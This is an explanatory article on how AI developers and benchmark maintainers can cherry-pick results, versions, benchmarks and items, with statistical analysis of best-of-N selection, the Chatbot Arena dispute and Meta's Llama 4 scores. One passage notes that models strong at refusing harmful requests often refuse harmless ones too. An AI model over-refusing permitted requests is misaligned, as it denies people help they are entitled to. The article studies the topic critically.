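# Cherry-picking in AI benchmark publication: how developers and maintainers can select the results and questions that become visible

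## What a benchmark score is and who decides what gets published

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, called items, and a rule for scoring the answers. An item can be a multiple-choice question about chemistry, a photograph to label or a bug to fix in a computer program. The score is usually the percentage of items that a model gets right. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) traces the modern form to the late 1980s, when DARPA, a US defence research agency, wanted to know whether the AI projects it funded were making progress. DARPA set research groups concrete problems, published data for building their systems, and judged the systems on data it had held back.

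Scores now matter to many more people than one funder. AI companies use them to promote new models, and other companies use them to decide which tools to buy, as Ganhotra describes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026). Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators also use benchmarks to help determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, as Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025).

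Two parties make choices before a benchmark score reaches readers. The developer is the company or group that builds the model. The maintainer is the person or organization that chooses the benchmark's items, runs its leaderboard (a public ranking of models by score), or does both. Each may already know some results when making these choices.

### From candidate items to a published score

Much of the work behind SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, happens before any developer tests a model on it. The benchmark derives from SWE-bench, whose items come from real faults that programmers had reported and fixed in 12 open-source projects. The model receives the fault report and the code and writes a repair. Hidden tests then check that the repair works and breaks nothing else.

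OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how the company worked with SWE-bench's authors to choose a better set of tasks from 1,699 candidates. Three software developers rated each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious problem, such as a vague description or a test that would reject correct repairs. This removed 68.3% of the candidates. From the remaining 540 or so, OpenAI kept as many of the long tasks as it could and chose the others at random to reach 500.

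The choice of items roughly doubled the score of OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the new one. OpenAI argued that it had removed impossible items rather than merely hard ones, citing the fact that scores also rose among items of similar difficulty. It released the ratings and the instructions to raters, so outsiders can retrace the selection. However, OpenAI was choosing items for a test that its own models would take, and few maintainers have such a direct interest in the outcome.

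The developer, which may have several versions of a model, then chooses which to release or submit. Testing N versions or runs and publishing only the highest score is called best-of-N selection, which researchers have studied on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. A developer can also use a different version for each benchmark, in which case every score can be accurate even though no single model achieved them all. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, said that the company's Llama 4 team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results".

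Somebody must also choose the test settings, which are everything besides the model that affects a score: the prompt, the tools, the surrounding software, the number of attempts and the computing budget. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection from the same parent benchmark, ranged from 2.7% with an early piece of surrounding software to 28.3% with a later one, with no change to the model.

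The developer normally chooses the test settings for scores in a product announcement. The maintainer chooses them for SWE-bench's default leaderboard, which runs every model in the same software environment. Independent testers also make their own choices. The research organisation Epoch AI, for example, discloses in *SWE-bench Verified* that it uses only the 484 of 500 items it could validate on its own systems, and that it substantially upgraded its surrounding software in February 2026.

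Finally, the developer decides which benchmark results to publish and which competitors to show beside its own model. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) adds that whoever makes the comparison usually re-scores those competitors as well. Selective reporting means publishing some results and withholding others because of what they show.

| Choice | Who usually makes it | What an outsider can usually see |
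|---|---|---|
| Items | Maintainer | The final items, unless they are private; the rejected ones only if the maintainer releases them |
| Version | Developer | The version named beside the score, but not the number of others tested |
| Benchmarks | Developer | The benchmarks in the announcement, but not those run and left out |
| Test settings | Developer in its own announcements; maintainer or independent tester elsewhere | Whatever the tester documents, and seldom the settings it tried and discarded |
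| Whether to publish | Developer, within any leaderboard rules | A score or a gap, with no sign of whether a test took place |

The last column depends heavily on goodwill. *GardenBench* (2026) describes the evaluation of language models as largely a closed-door practice. One study that Eriksson and colleagues review found that only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with scripts for replicating the results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers vary considerably in how they report tests of chemical and biological knowledge. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) introduced draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026, it wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

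### How far chance moves a score

A benchmark score is uncertain even when nobody cherry-picks results or questions. The items in a benchmark are a sample of the similar items its maintainer could have used, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its work on evaluation statistics, gives the usual calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the item results by the square root of the number of items.

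Take a model that truly solves 70% of tasks of a certain kind, and test it on 500 of them. If each item counts as simply right or wrong, the standard error is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 500) ≈ 0.0205,

or about 2 percentage points. In roughly 19 tests out of 20 the score will fall between 66% and 74%. Two models of exactly this ability, each tested on its own set of 500 items, would end up more than 3 points apart about three times in ten. On a shared set the gap would usually be smaller, since both models would face the same easy and hard items. Greater precision is expensive: halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

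NIST distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the particular items in a test, from "generalized accuracy", its performance across the wider population of similar tasks. A developer can truthfully report that its model leads in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence that it leads in generalized accuracy is weak.

Generalizing from the score to the wider population also requires assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are together sufficient: the test data are independent of the model, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Selecting scores undermines the first condition. Chance is as likely to raise an unselected score as to lower it, but a developer that looks at several scores and keeps the highest will tend to keep ones that chance raised, so the error no longer averages out. Freiesleben and Zezulka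 add that some dependence between model and test is tolerable, but the margins of error may then have to be much wider.

### What counts as cherry-picking

Cherry-picking means letting results influence which results or items become visible, without telling readers how the choice was made. A developer that publishes its best score out of 20 and also reports the other 19 is not cherry-picking, because readers can see the selection and allow for it. Nor is a developer that names its benchmarks before testing and reports all of them, because the results did not affect what it published.

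Cherry-picked results can mislead readers even when every number is accurate. Suppose a developer tests its model on ten benchmarks, beats its strongest rival on four and publishes only those four. Anyone who repeats those tests will confirm the figures, but readers who assume the four were the whole comparison will get a false impression because they can't see the six unfavourable results.

Maintainers can also cherry-pick items. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) warn in *Benchmarking is Broken* that benchmark creators may assemble items that favour particular models, and that developers may highlight the subsets of tasks on which their models do well. Some maintainers keep or drop items according to how a chosen group of models answers them, a rule called a panel filter here. Using a panel filter is not cherry-picking if the maintainer explains the rule, but it may still skew the scores.

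Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Unlike cherry-picking, which affects only what readers learn about a model's performance, contamination changes the performance itself. It can happen by accident when a developer trains on text from the public internet. In a 2023 test that Eriksson and colleagues recount, GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems published before 5 September 2021 but solved none of those added later. Its score on the older problems was a real result, but it probably reflected memory more than skill.

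A developer can also tune a model to a test without using its items, for instance by choosing training examples that closely resemble them. *The Benchmark Trap* compares the effect to memorisation. This narrow tuning is a form of gaming, which means raising a score in ways that do not improve the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Best-of-N selection is also gaming to the extent that it rewards luck. Selective reporting can be cherry-picking without being gaming, because leaving a bad result out of an announcement does not raise any individual score.

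Fabrication means reporting a score that no test produced. Repeating the test under the same settings can expose a fabricated score, but it will often confirm a cherry-picked one.

### Three test cases

Suppose a developer tests five versions of a model, releases the one with the highest score, tests it again on new items and publishes only the second score. This is not cherry-picking, because the published score did not exist when the developer chose which version to release. If that version truly solves 70% of such tasks and reached 74% on the first test through luck, the luck will not carry over and the second score should be near 70%.

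Government evaluators recommend the same separation when testers adjust prompts and other settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and reporting results only on the other 20–30%, which evaluators have not looked at during tuning. It calls failure to keep the sets apart "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of work. The developer in the example must still publish the second score whatever it is, because retesting until it gets a score it likes would again be choosing among results.

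Faulty problems are a good reason to leave out a benchmark, provided the developer would also have left it out after a high score. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. Experienced engineers had reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of those problems. OpenAI also found that models from three companies, including OpenAI itself, could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory.

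Under the definition, OpenAI's decision to drop the benchmark was not cherry-picking, because it told readers how it had reached the decision. Results did influence which items it reviewed. It looked at items that a model had failed, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct answers but a poor way to find tests that accept wrong ones. Readers can take this into account because OpenAI described its method. If OpenAI had silently dropped the benchmark for the same sound reasons, that would still not have been cherry-picking, but no outsider could have known.

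Dropping a benchmark because of a poor score, and keeping quiet about it, is the plainest form of cherry-picking. But a benchmark can be faulty and embarrassing at the same time, which can make the developer's motive hard to judge. When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended another programming benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. Less than five months later, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. Critics pointed out that a rival model, Grok 4.5, had just overtaken OpenAI's on SWE-Bench Pro, according to Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), a reposted article whose headline asks whether OpenAI was applying a double standard.

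The timing is only grounds for suspicion. The article offers no evidence on the key question of whether OpenAI would have audited and rejected the benchmark if its own model had stayed ahead. Outsiders can check whether the tasks are broken, but not what OpenAI would have done in that case. Even if the audit is correct, OpenAI may have had a self-interested reason for starting it.

### How widespread the concern is

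Criticism of benchmarks has grown quickly. Eriksson and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed about 100 studies from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later, and sorted the criticism into nine groups. They discuss cherry-picking under gaming and link it to poor documentation, because others cannot tell how developers arrived at a score if the developers do not release the details of the test. The review deliberately collected works critical of benchmarks, so it shows how broad the concern is but not how often developers or maintainers cherry-pick.

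The review summarises an earlier taxonomy from 2021, in which Liao and colleagues found similar failures across many branches of machine learning. These include differences in how researchers implement the same test, errors in building test sets, repeated use of one test set until models fit its quirks, and comparisons with inadequate competitors. Much of this can come from carelessness, without anyone selecting results.

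*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on a common scale of capability and difficulty, tested whether models appear more capable on benchmarks that leading developers have publicly reported than on other benchmarks. They should if developers tuned their models towards the reported benchmarks or reported them strategically. The analysis found no statistically significant difference. The comparison is coarse because a benchmark counts as reported once any leading developer has published a single score on it. The result is some evidence against a large effect across the industry, but a developer that left one bad score out of one announcement would barely affect it.

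## Testing many versions of a model and publishing the best

Developers usually finish building a model with several candidates for release, which differ in their training data, settings or random starting points. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) write in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that these versions usually excel at different tasks but perform about equally well overall. The developer has to pick one, and it is reasonable to use a benchmark score to do so. But if the developer then publishes that same score, readers can't correct for the luck in it unless they know how many versions the developer tested and how much the scores varied.

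### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model. Each score differs from the versions' true ability by an independent random error that is equally likely to be positive or negative. The highest score is below their true ability only if all ten scores are, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,024.

With two versions, the higher score equals the average of the two scores plus half the gap between them. The average is as likely to be too high as too low, so the expected excess is half the expected gap. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the expected gap is 2s/√π, or about 1.13s, and the higher score exceeds the truth by about 0.56s on average.

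Larger numbers of versions require an integral. If F(x) is the probability that one score is below x, the probability that all N scores are below x is F(x)^N. The expected excess of the best score over the truth is then

∫ [F(x) − F(x)^N] dx,

taken over all possible scores. F(x)^N is smaller than F(x) wherever F(x) lies between 0 and 1, so the excess is positive whenever there are at least two versions and their scores vary at all. Singh and colleagues use this argument to prove that the best of several noisy scores is biased upwards, whatever the shape of the distribution. For normal errors the excess comes to 1.54s with ten versions and 1.87s with 20.

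In the earlier example of 500 items and 70% true accuracy, s is about 2.05 percentage points, which gives the following figures.

| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess of the best score | Excess on 500 items at 70% true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16s | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 1.54s | 3.2 points |
| 20 | 1.87s | 3.8 points |
| 50 | 2.25s | 4.6 points |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few versions. Going from one version to ten adds 3.2 points, and going from ten to 50 adds less than half that.

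A few points can decide which model ranks first. Suppose one developer tests ten versions of a model, and a rival tests a single model that is just as good as each of them. Each of the 11 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the developer with ten of them will rank first about 91% of the time.

### Why shared items shrink the effect

The figures in the table assume that each version is tested on its own set of items. In practice, a developer usually runs all its versions on the same benchmark, so an unusually easy set of items raises every score together. This shared error still makes the published score uncertain, but it does not affect which version scores highest. The expected excess therefore comes only from the part of the error that differs between versions. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two versions, the expected excess for ten versions falls from 1.54s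 to 1.54s√(1 − ρ).

Suppose every version always solves 60% of the items, never solves another 20%, and solves the remaining 20% half the time. True accuracy is still 70%, but results can differ between versions on only about 100 of the 500 items. The number of those items that a version solves has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, which is one percentage point of the total score. The best of ten versions will then score about 1.5 points above the true accuracy, instead of 3.2.

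Real versions would probably fall between these two figures. Two equally good versions won't do equally well on every item, since one may be better at algebra and the other at geometry, and the more they differ in this way, the more their scores can differ by chance.

The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs of a single version. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a second run on the same items can give a slightly different score. A developer can exploit this randomness by publishing the best of ten runs, or remove most of it by publishing their average.

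### When some versions really are better

Usually some versions really are better than others, although the calculation so far has assumed that they are equally good and that any lead is luck. If their true abilities vary around the group's average with standard deviation t, and the test errors still have standard deviation s, the scores will vary with standard deviation √(t² + s²). The best of ten will then lead the group's average by about 1.54 times that amount.

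A version can come first because it is good or because it was lucky, and quality and luck each contribute to the expected lead in proportion to their variance. If t is the standard deviation of quality across versions and s is the standard deviation of luck, then on average a share t²/(t² + s²) of the lead is real and the remaining s²/(t² + s²) is luck.

Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model on a leaderboard that gives ratings in points, and the true ratings and the measurement errors both have a standard deviation of 10 points (t = s = 10). The scores then have a standard deviation of √200, or about 14 points, and the best version is expected to score about 22 points above the average. On a new test, its lead should fall to about 11 points, because half of the original lead came from measurement error.

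| True spread t (with s = 10 and ten versions) | Expected lead | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 0 | 15.4 |
| 5 | 17.2 | 3.4 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 21.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 20 | 34.4 | 27.5 | 6.9 |

Greater differences in ability increase the lead but reduce the part of it due to luck, because the most able version more often scores highest. A big lead over the other versions therefore does not by itself show that a score is misleading. More precise testing also reduces the part due to luck. As s approaches zero, the lead shrinks towards 1.54t, which is due entirely to differences in ability.

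"Real" here means only that the version is better at whatever the benchmark rewards. If a developer has tuned some versions to the benchmark more heavily than others, the effect of that tuning is part of t and will appear again on a new test of the same kind.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

The main public dispute about best-of-N selection concerns Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena. This leaderboard has no fixed set of questions. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) compares the resulting ratings to those of chess players and says people now use the leaderboard to judge billions of dollars of investment.

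Arena calculates the ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests. Each model has one rating R, and the probability that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Arena chooses the ratings that make the observed votes most likely. A 22-point lead over another model corresponds to winning 53% of the votes between the two, and a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64%.

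The leading models have similar scores. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the top model on the leaderboard was beating the twentieth only 58% of the time. That win rate corresponds to a gap of about 56 points, or roughly three points per place, so an 11-point bonus from luck could move a model up three or four places.

The random error depends on the number of votes. For a model facing opponents of equal strength, Singh and colleagues put the standard error at about 347/√n points after n votes, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. Each version on Arena collects its own votes on its own prompts, so the errors are close to independent and the discount for shared items hardly applies.

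The Bradley-Terry model is an approximation, and it is least accurate for closely related AI models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the ratings predicted. The paper attributes this to voters comparing near-copies on the few details in which they differ. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so the correction matters more to a developer comparing its new version with its old one than to a reader comparing companies.

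Hays and colleagues simulated votes to measure how much a developer could gain from luck alone. They treated Arena's published ratings on 1 January 2026 as the true ratings and entered extra copies of existing models. Some models rose seven or more places with one extra copy, because many rivals had nearly the same rating. The gains were larger on leaderboards for specific uses, such as coding, where each pair of models had 30 votes or fewer. The simulation assumed that the Bradley-Terry model was exactly right, an assumption that favors Arena.

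All the copies in that simulation were public, and the developer benefited because only its highest-placed copy counted. Hays and colleagues propose that developers rank their own models, and that the leaderboard never rate a model above one that its developer ranked higher. A developer with two identical copies would then have to decide in advance which to rank first, so the second copy would not improve its chances. In private testing, the developer can choose a version after seeing the votes, and the public never sees the versions it rejects.

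### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

Singh and colleagues worked at the AI company Cohere, several universities and a non-profit laboratory. They began their study after noticing that Arena seemed to show a Cohere model less often than its competitors. In November 2024 they asked Arena's organisers about this and learned that some developers were testing several versions in private. They disclose this history, which is relevant to judging their findings because Cohere competes on the leaderboard they audited.

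The study combined records of about two million contests with leaderboard data on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Arena's released data did not include private tests. To find them, the researchers ran a program that entered Arena about 150 times a day between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so this should not have affected the ratings.

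In 5,864 contests, the program found 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. It found ten from Google and seven from Amazon, but none from academic laboratories. A smaller search of Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images found another 16 from Meta.

These counts rely mainly on the models' self-identification, which is not always reliable. Some of Arena's own experimental systems identified themselves as OpenAI or Google models, and the researchers had to reassign them. The search also covered only three months, and Meta's total might have looked less exceptional if other companies had been preparing releases then.

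More importantly, the researchers could not see the private versions' scores, so they could not measure how much Meta gained. As a rough guide, the formula implies that the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 2.0s above its true level, or 13 points if each had received 3,000 votes.

#### Two trials on the live leaderboard

The researchers also tried the strategy. In March 2025 they submitted Cohere's Aya Vision 8B twice under different names, without telling Arena that the two models were identical. One copy scored 1069, with an error range of 19 to 23 points, and the other scored 1052, with a range of 21 to 22. Four other models ranked between them on the leaderboard.

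Chance could easily explain the gap. If the ranges are the usual 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about one time in four. Yet a developer who was free to choose between the two scores could have published the higher one and gained four places.

The second trial used two versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, both strong candidates in Cohere's internal tests. One scored 1097, with a range of 25 to 29 points, and the other scored 1059, with a range of 18 to 23. Nine other models scored between them.

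The evidence of a real difference is stronger here. Although the two ranges overlap, a gap of 38 points would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, on the same assumption about the intervals. But Singh and colleagues describe the two figures as the "extreme ends" of the scores obtained, so the typical gap may have been smaller.

#### The simulated gain

Singh and colleagues also simulated a developer choosing the best from a group of versions with an average rating of 1200. In their preprint's summary of findings, the gain is about 100 points for ten versions, but in the main discussion and an appendix, the same simulation yields about 50 points for 20. These results can't both be right, because testing more versions cannot reduce the expected maximum. Neither the abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* as published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025 nor the slides by Singh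 and colleagues give a figure for the simulated gain.

Both figures depend on how much the versions vary. For ten versions to produce a gain of 100 points, their scores must have a standard deviation of about 65 points; for 20 versions to produce a gain of 50, it must be about 27. Random error after 3,000 votes per version is only 6.3 points, so nearly all of the simulated gain would have to come from real differences in quality.

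The preprint's appendix also gives a formula for the gain that uses √(2 ln N), an approximation for very large N. For the numbers of versions in the dispute, the approximation is too high. It gives 2.15 for ten versions and 2.45 for 20, while the exact values are 1.54 and 1.87.

#### The value of the data

Private testing also gives developers data they can use for training, because Arena shares conversations from the tests with the developers of unreleased models. When Cohere went from testing one version on Arena to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

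To test how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained otherwise similar models on different mixtures of data. Raising Arena's share of the mixture from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result does not show that human voters' ratings would rise as much. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but the experiment still illustrates how part of t, the true spread between versions, could reflect tuning to one audience.

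The study also criticised Arena for showing some models much more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of the sampled contests, compared with 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka. By early 2025 Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, though its code listed only 47 as retired. A model that appears more often collects votes faster, which gives its developer more data and a more precise rating. Arena answered that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

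### Arena's reply and what the arithmetic supports

Arena disputed most of the findings on private testing. It argued that the two identical models' scores had overlapping error ranges, so the difference between them was ordinary noise. It dismissed the 100-point simulation, saying that it only showed randomly generated numbers with a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes came in. It also said that any developer could test as many versions as Arena had room for.

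Arena is right about the simulation. A gain of 50 or 100 points results from the assumed spread between versions, and no one has shown that real versions on Arena differ by that much. Even if they did, most of the gain would be genuine. For 20 versions with 3,000 votes each and a 50-point lead, luck would account for only about three points.

The preprint's appendix obscures this by calling the whole expected lead "bias". It warns that when versions differ in quality, the bias does not vanish however many votes they collect, but what remains is the best version's real advantage over the average one. Arena makes the same point when it argues that it is good to help developers find their best models. Someone choosing a model needs to know how good the released version is, and the abandoned versions are irrelevant to that.

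The two sides are closer than their argument suggests on how many points luck alone adds to the best score. For 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, the preprint's formula gives 17.7 points, the exact calculation gives 14.3, and Arena's estimate is 11. If the versions differed in true ability with a standard deviation of about 5 points, the exact calculation would also give 11.

But neighbouring models on the leaderboard are only about three points apart, so 11 points matters, and Singh and colleagues are right that private testing could move a model several places by luck. Arena's argument about overlapping ranges does not answer this, because picking the best of several versions works by exploiting ordinary noise. Careful readers can see from the ranges that two models may be equally good, but Hays and colleagues note that in March 2026 Arena was still ranking models without ties.

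Arena's strongest argument is that it keeps collecting votes. The earlier selection doesn't affect new votes, so their random error is as likely to lower the rating as to raise it. How much this helps depends on whether the old votes still count. If Arena combines 3,000 votes from private testing with 2,000 new ones, 60% of the original inflation from luck remains in the rating. If it uses only the new votes, the expected inflation is zero. Hays and colleagues accept private testing only if votes from the test are excluded from the public ranking.

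Before the dispute, Arena announced the scores of privately tested models once they had 2,000 votes, including votes from the private testing. A model's first public score could therefore be based entirely on the votes its developer had used to choose it. After 2,000 votes the standard error is about 7.8 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would be rated about 16 points too high. Later votes could correct the rating, but by then the press might have reported the inflated score.

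Separating luck from quality does not settle whether private testing is fair to other developers. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker group of models beat a stronger one because the weaker group's developer could choose among several private versions, while the stronger group's developer submitted only one. Some of that advantage may be real quality, but a developer that does not know it can test several versions misses the chance to find its own best one.

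Arena replied that on 1 March 2024 it had published its rules for testing unreleased models, and that since January 2025 it had helped Cohere test nine such models, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere had tested none before their study. Arena also promised to "explicitly state" in future that every developer may test several versions, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear. The evidence supports Arena's claim that private testing was not secret, but also the complaint that some developers knew more than others about how to use it.

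### Arena's rules in 2026

In its reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena would mark the model's score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. The rule it later adopted, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (last updated on 30 April 2026), applies the label "preliminary" to any model whose votes came from before its release, however many versions the developer tested. The label stays until Arena has "enough fresh votes", for which the policy gives no number.

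Arena's policy now explicitly allows all developers to test multiple versions before release, as far as its system allows. Each version appears under an anonymous label until it has at least 1,000 votes and a stable rating, or until the developer withdraws it. Arena then gives the developer the results privately and removes the version. But once Arena starts testing a publicly released model, it will not stop the test and will publish the score.

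Arena's rules also require the tested model and the released one to be the same. A developer can put a model on the leaderboard before general release if visitors can use it on Arena and the developer publicly commits to releasing it within two weeks. The developer must confirm in writing that the two models are identical. If Arena finds that they differ, it removes the model until it can retest it.

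Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated and apparently later version of the policy, keeps these rules and tightens some, such as by requiring public access to be global. It also drops a sentence that had let developers choose a system prompt when Arena tests a public model. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before a visitor's question.

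Neither text requires Arena or the developer to publish how many versions the developer tested, what the others scored or which ones it withdrew. Neither says whether votes from private testing still count after the "preliminary" label is removed. Arena releases only a fraction of its data, and in 2025 Singh and colleagues found that private contests were missing from what it released. Arena nevertheless writes that anyone can use the released data to audit the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues also asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private versions, perhaps three at a time. Arena has adopted neither and keeps no public register of all submissions.

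The undisclosed number of versions, N, matters most while a score is preliminary, because readers need it to estimate how much of the score may be luck. Once a rating is based only on new votes, the number of abandoned versions no longer biases it, but knowing that number would still help readers judge how hard the developer tried to please Arena's voters in particular.

### Llama 4 Maverick

New votes do not help if the leaderboard ranks a different model from the one people can use. In the spring of 2025, Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick optimised for conversation, under the name Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. It reached second place with a rating of 1417, according to Skila AI, an AI news site, while the version Meta released to the public placed 32nd.

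Luck is a poor explanation for a drop of 30 places. If 27 versions were equally good and each received 2,000 votes, luck would raise the highest rating by about 16 points. On the leaderboard that Hays and colleagues examined in 2026, first and twentieth place were more than three times that far apart. The spacing was probably different in 2025, but voters must have liked the experimental version much more than the released one. Collecting more votes on the experimental version would only have confirmed its high rating.

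The score was therefore probably a fair measure of the model that was tested, which was not the one people could download. Meta partly disclosed the difference by including "Experimental" in the name on the leaderboard, but readers who took second place to describe the downloadable model were badly misled. Arena now requires the two models to be identical, which directly addresses this problem.

Meta's public explanations changed. Ahmad Al-Dahle, speaking for the company, first said that other people had difficulty reproducing its results because cloud services differed, as Particle.news recounts in *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. Such differences can affect a model's performance, but they cannot explain why Meta entered a different version on Arena.

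LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit," as quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. In the same interview, he described the use of different models for different benchmarks. According to Particle.news, he also said that the affair had made Meta's leadership lose confidence in the AI team and led Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to reorganise the company's AI work.

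LeCun was well placed to know, though he was leaving to start his own company and was openly critical of Meta's direction. The reports of the interview do not identify the models or benchmarks, or explain how the team matched models to benchmarks. His statement is good evidence that Meta's team selected versions by benchmark, but it does not show how much this raised each score.

The practice can mislead even when luck plays no part. Suppose a developer has ten versions and four benchmarks, and a version's strength on one benchmark does not predict its strength on the others. Let t and s both be 2 percentage points on every benchmark. If the developer publishes the top score on each benchmark, those scores will exceed the group's average by about 4.4 points each. If it instead publishes all four scores of the version with the best average, the expected lead is only 2.2 points.

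Retesting would halve the lead in both cases. The developer that switched versions would still show a real lead of 2.2 points on every benchmark, while the best single version would show a lead of 1.1 points.

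## Choosing which benchmarks and test settings to report

A developer with only one version of a model can still choose which of its results to publish. Suppose it compares the model with an equally good rival on 20 independent benchmarks, and each model has an even chance of leading on any one of them. The chance that the developer's model leads on at least six is

1 − (1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 + 15,504) / 2^20 ≈ 0.979.

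The numbers in brackets count the ways of leading on exactly none, one, two, three, four or five of the 20 benchmarks. The developer can therefore publish a table of six wins and no losses about 98% of the time. In about 96% of cases, both models lead on at least six benchmarks, so the developer and its rival could each publish an accurate table in which its own model wins every row.

Even a developer with a weaker model can usually find enough wins to report. If the model has a 40% chance of leading on each of 20 benchmarks, and the results are independent, it will lead on at least six of them 87% of the time.

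Real benchmarks overlap, which reduces these chances. For example, a model that leads on one programming test will probably lead on another. In the following table, the gaps between the two models' scores follow a normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the gaps on any two benchmarks.

| Correlation ρ | Chance that a given model has at least six wins | Chance that both models do |
|---|---|---|
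| 0 | 98% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 43% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% |

At ρ = 0.5, every number of wins from zero to 20 is equally likely, so the probability is 15/21. At ρ = 1, the 20 benchmarks are effectively a single test, so one model wins all of them.

Researchers have only rough estimates of the overlap between benchmarks. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found a correlation of 0.72 across 34 models between scores on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that model rankings on reasoning tests matched those on knowledge tests about as closely as they matched those on other reasoning tests. But both samples mix strong and weak models, and these differences in overall ability raise every correlation.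 Close rivals have similar overall ability, so the correlation between their score gaps on two benchmarks is probably well below 0.72.

Developers have more room to choose among safety benchmarks, because the rankings these produce often agree only weakly. Desai and colleagues found that models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests of whether they answer harmless ones, with an average correlation of −0.42. A developer could make an overcautious model look good by reporting only the tests with harmful requests, or an overly permissive one by reporting only the tests with harmless requests.

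### Two demonstrations from time-series research

The UCR archive is a public collection of datasets for testing methods that classify time series, which are sequences of measurements such as heartbeats or monthly sales. In *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), its maintainers, Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, invented a deliberately useless method and used this kind of selection to make it look like an advance.

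In a mock research report, Dau and colleagues compared a useless method, called FQT, with the usual baseline on 20 datasets. The baseline gives each new series the label of the most similar series in the training data. FQT does the same after deleting the first quarter of every series. FQT's error rate was lower on all 20 datasets, by 0.8 to 6.8 percentage points, and all the figures came from real experiments.

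FQT cut the error rate by at least one point on only 19 of the 85 datasets then in the archive, and drew or lost on the other 66. Its losses were generally larger than its wins. On one dataset of medical images, its accuracy fell by 23 points.

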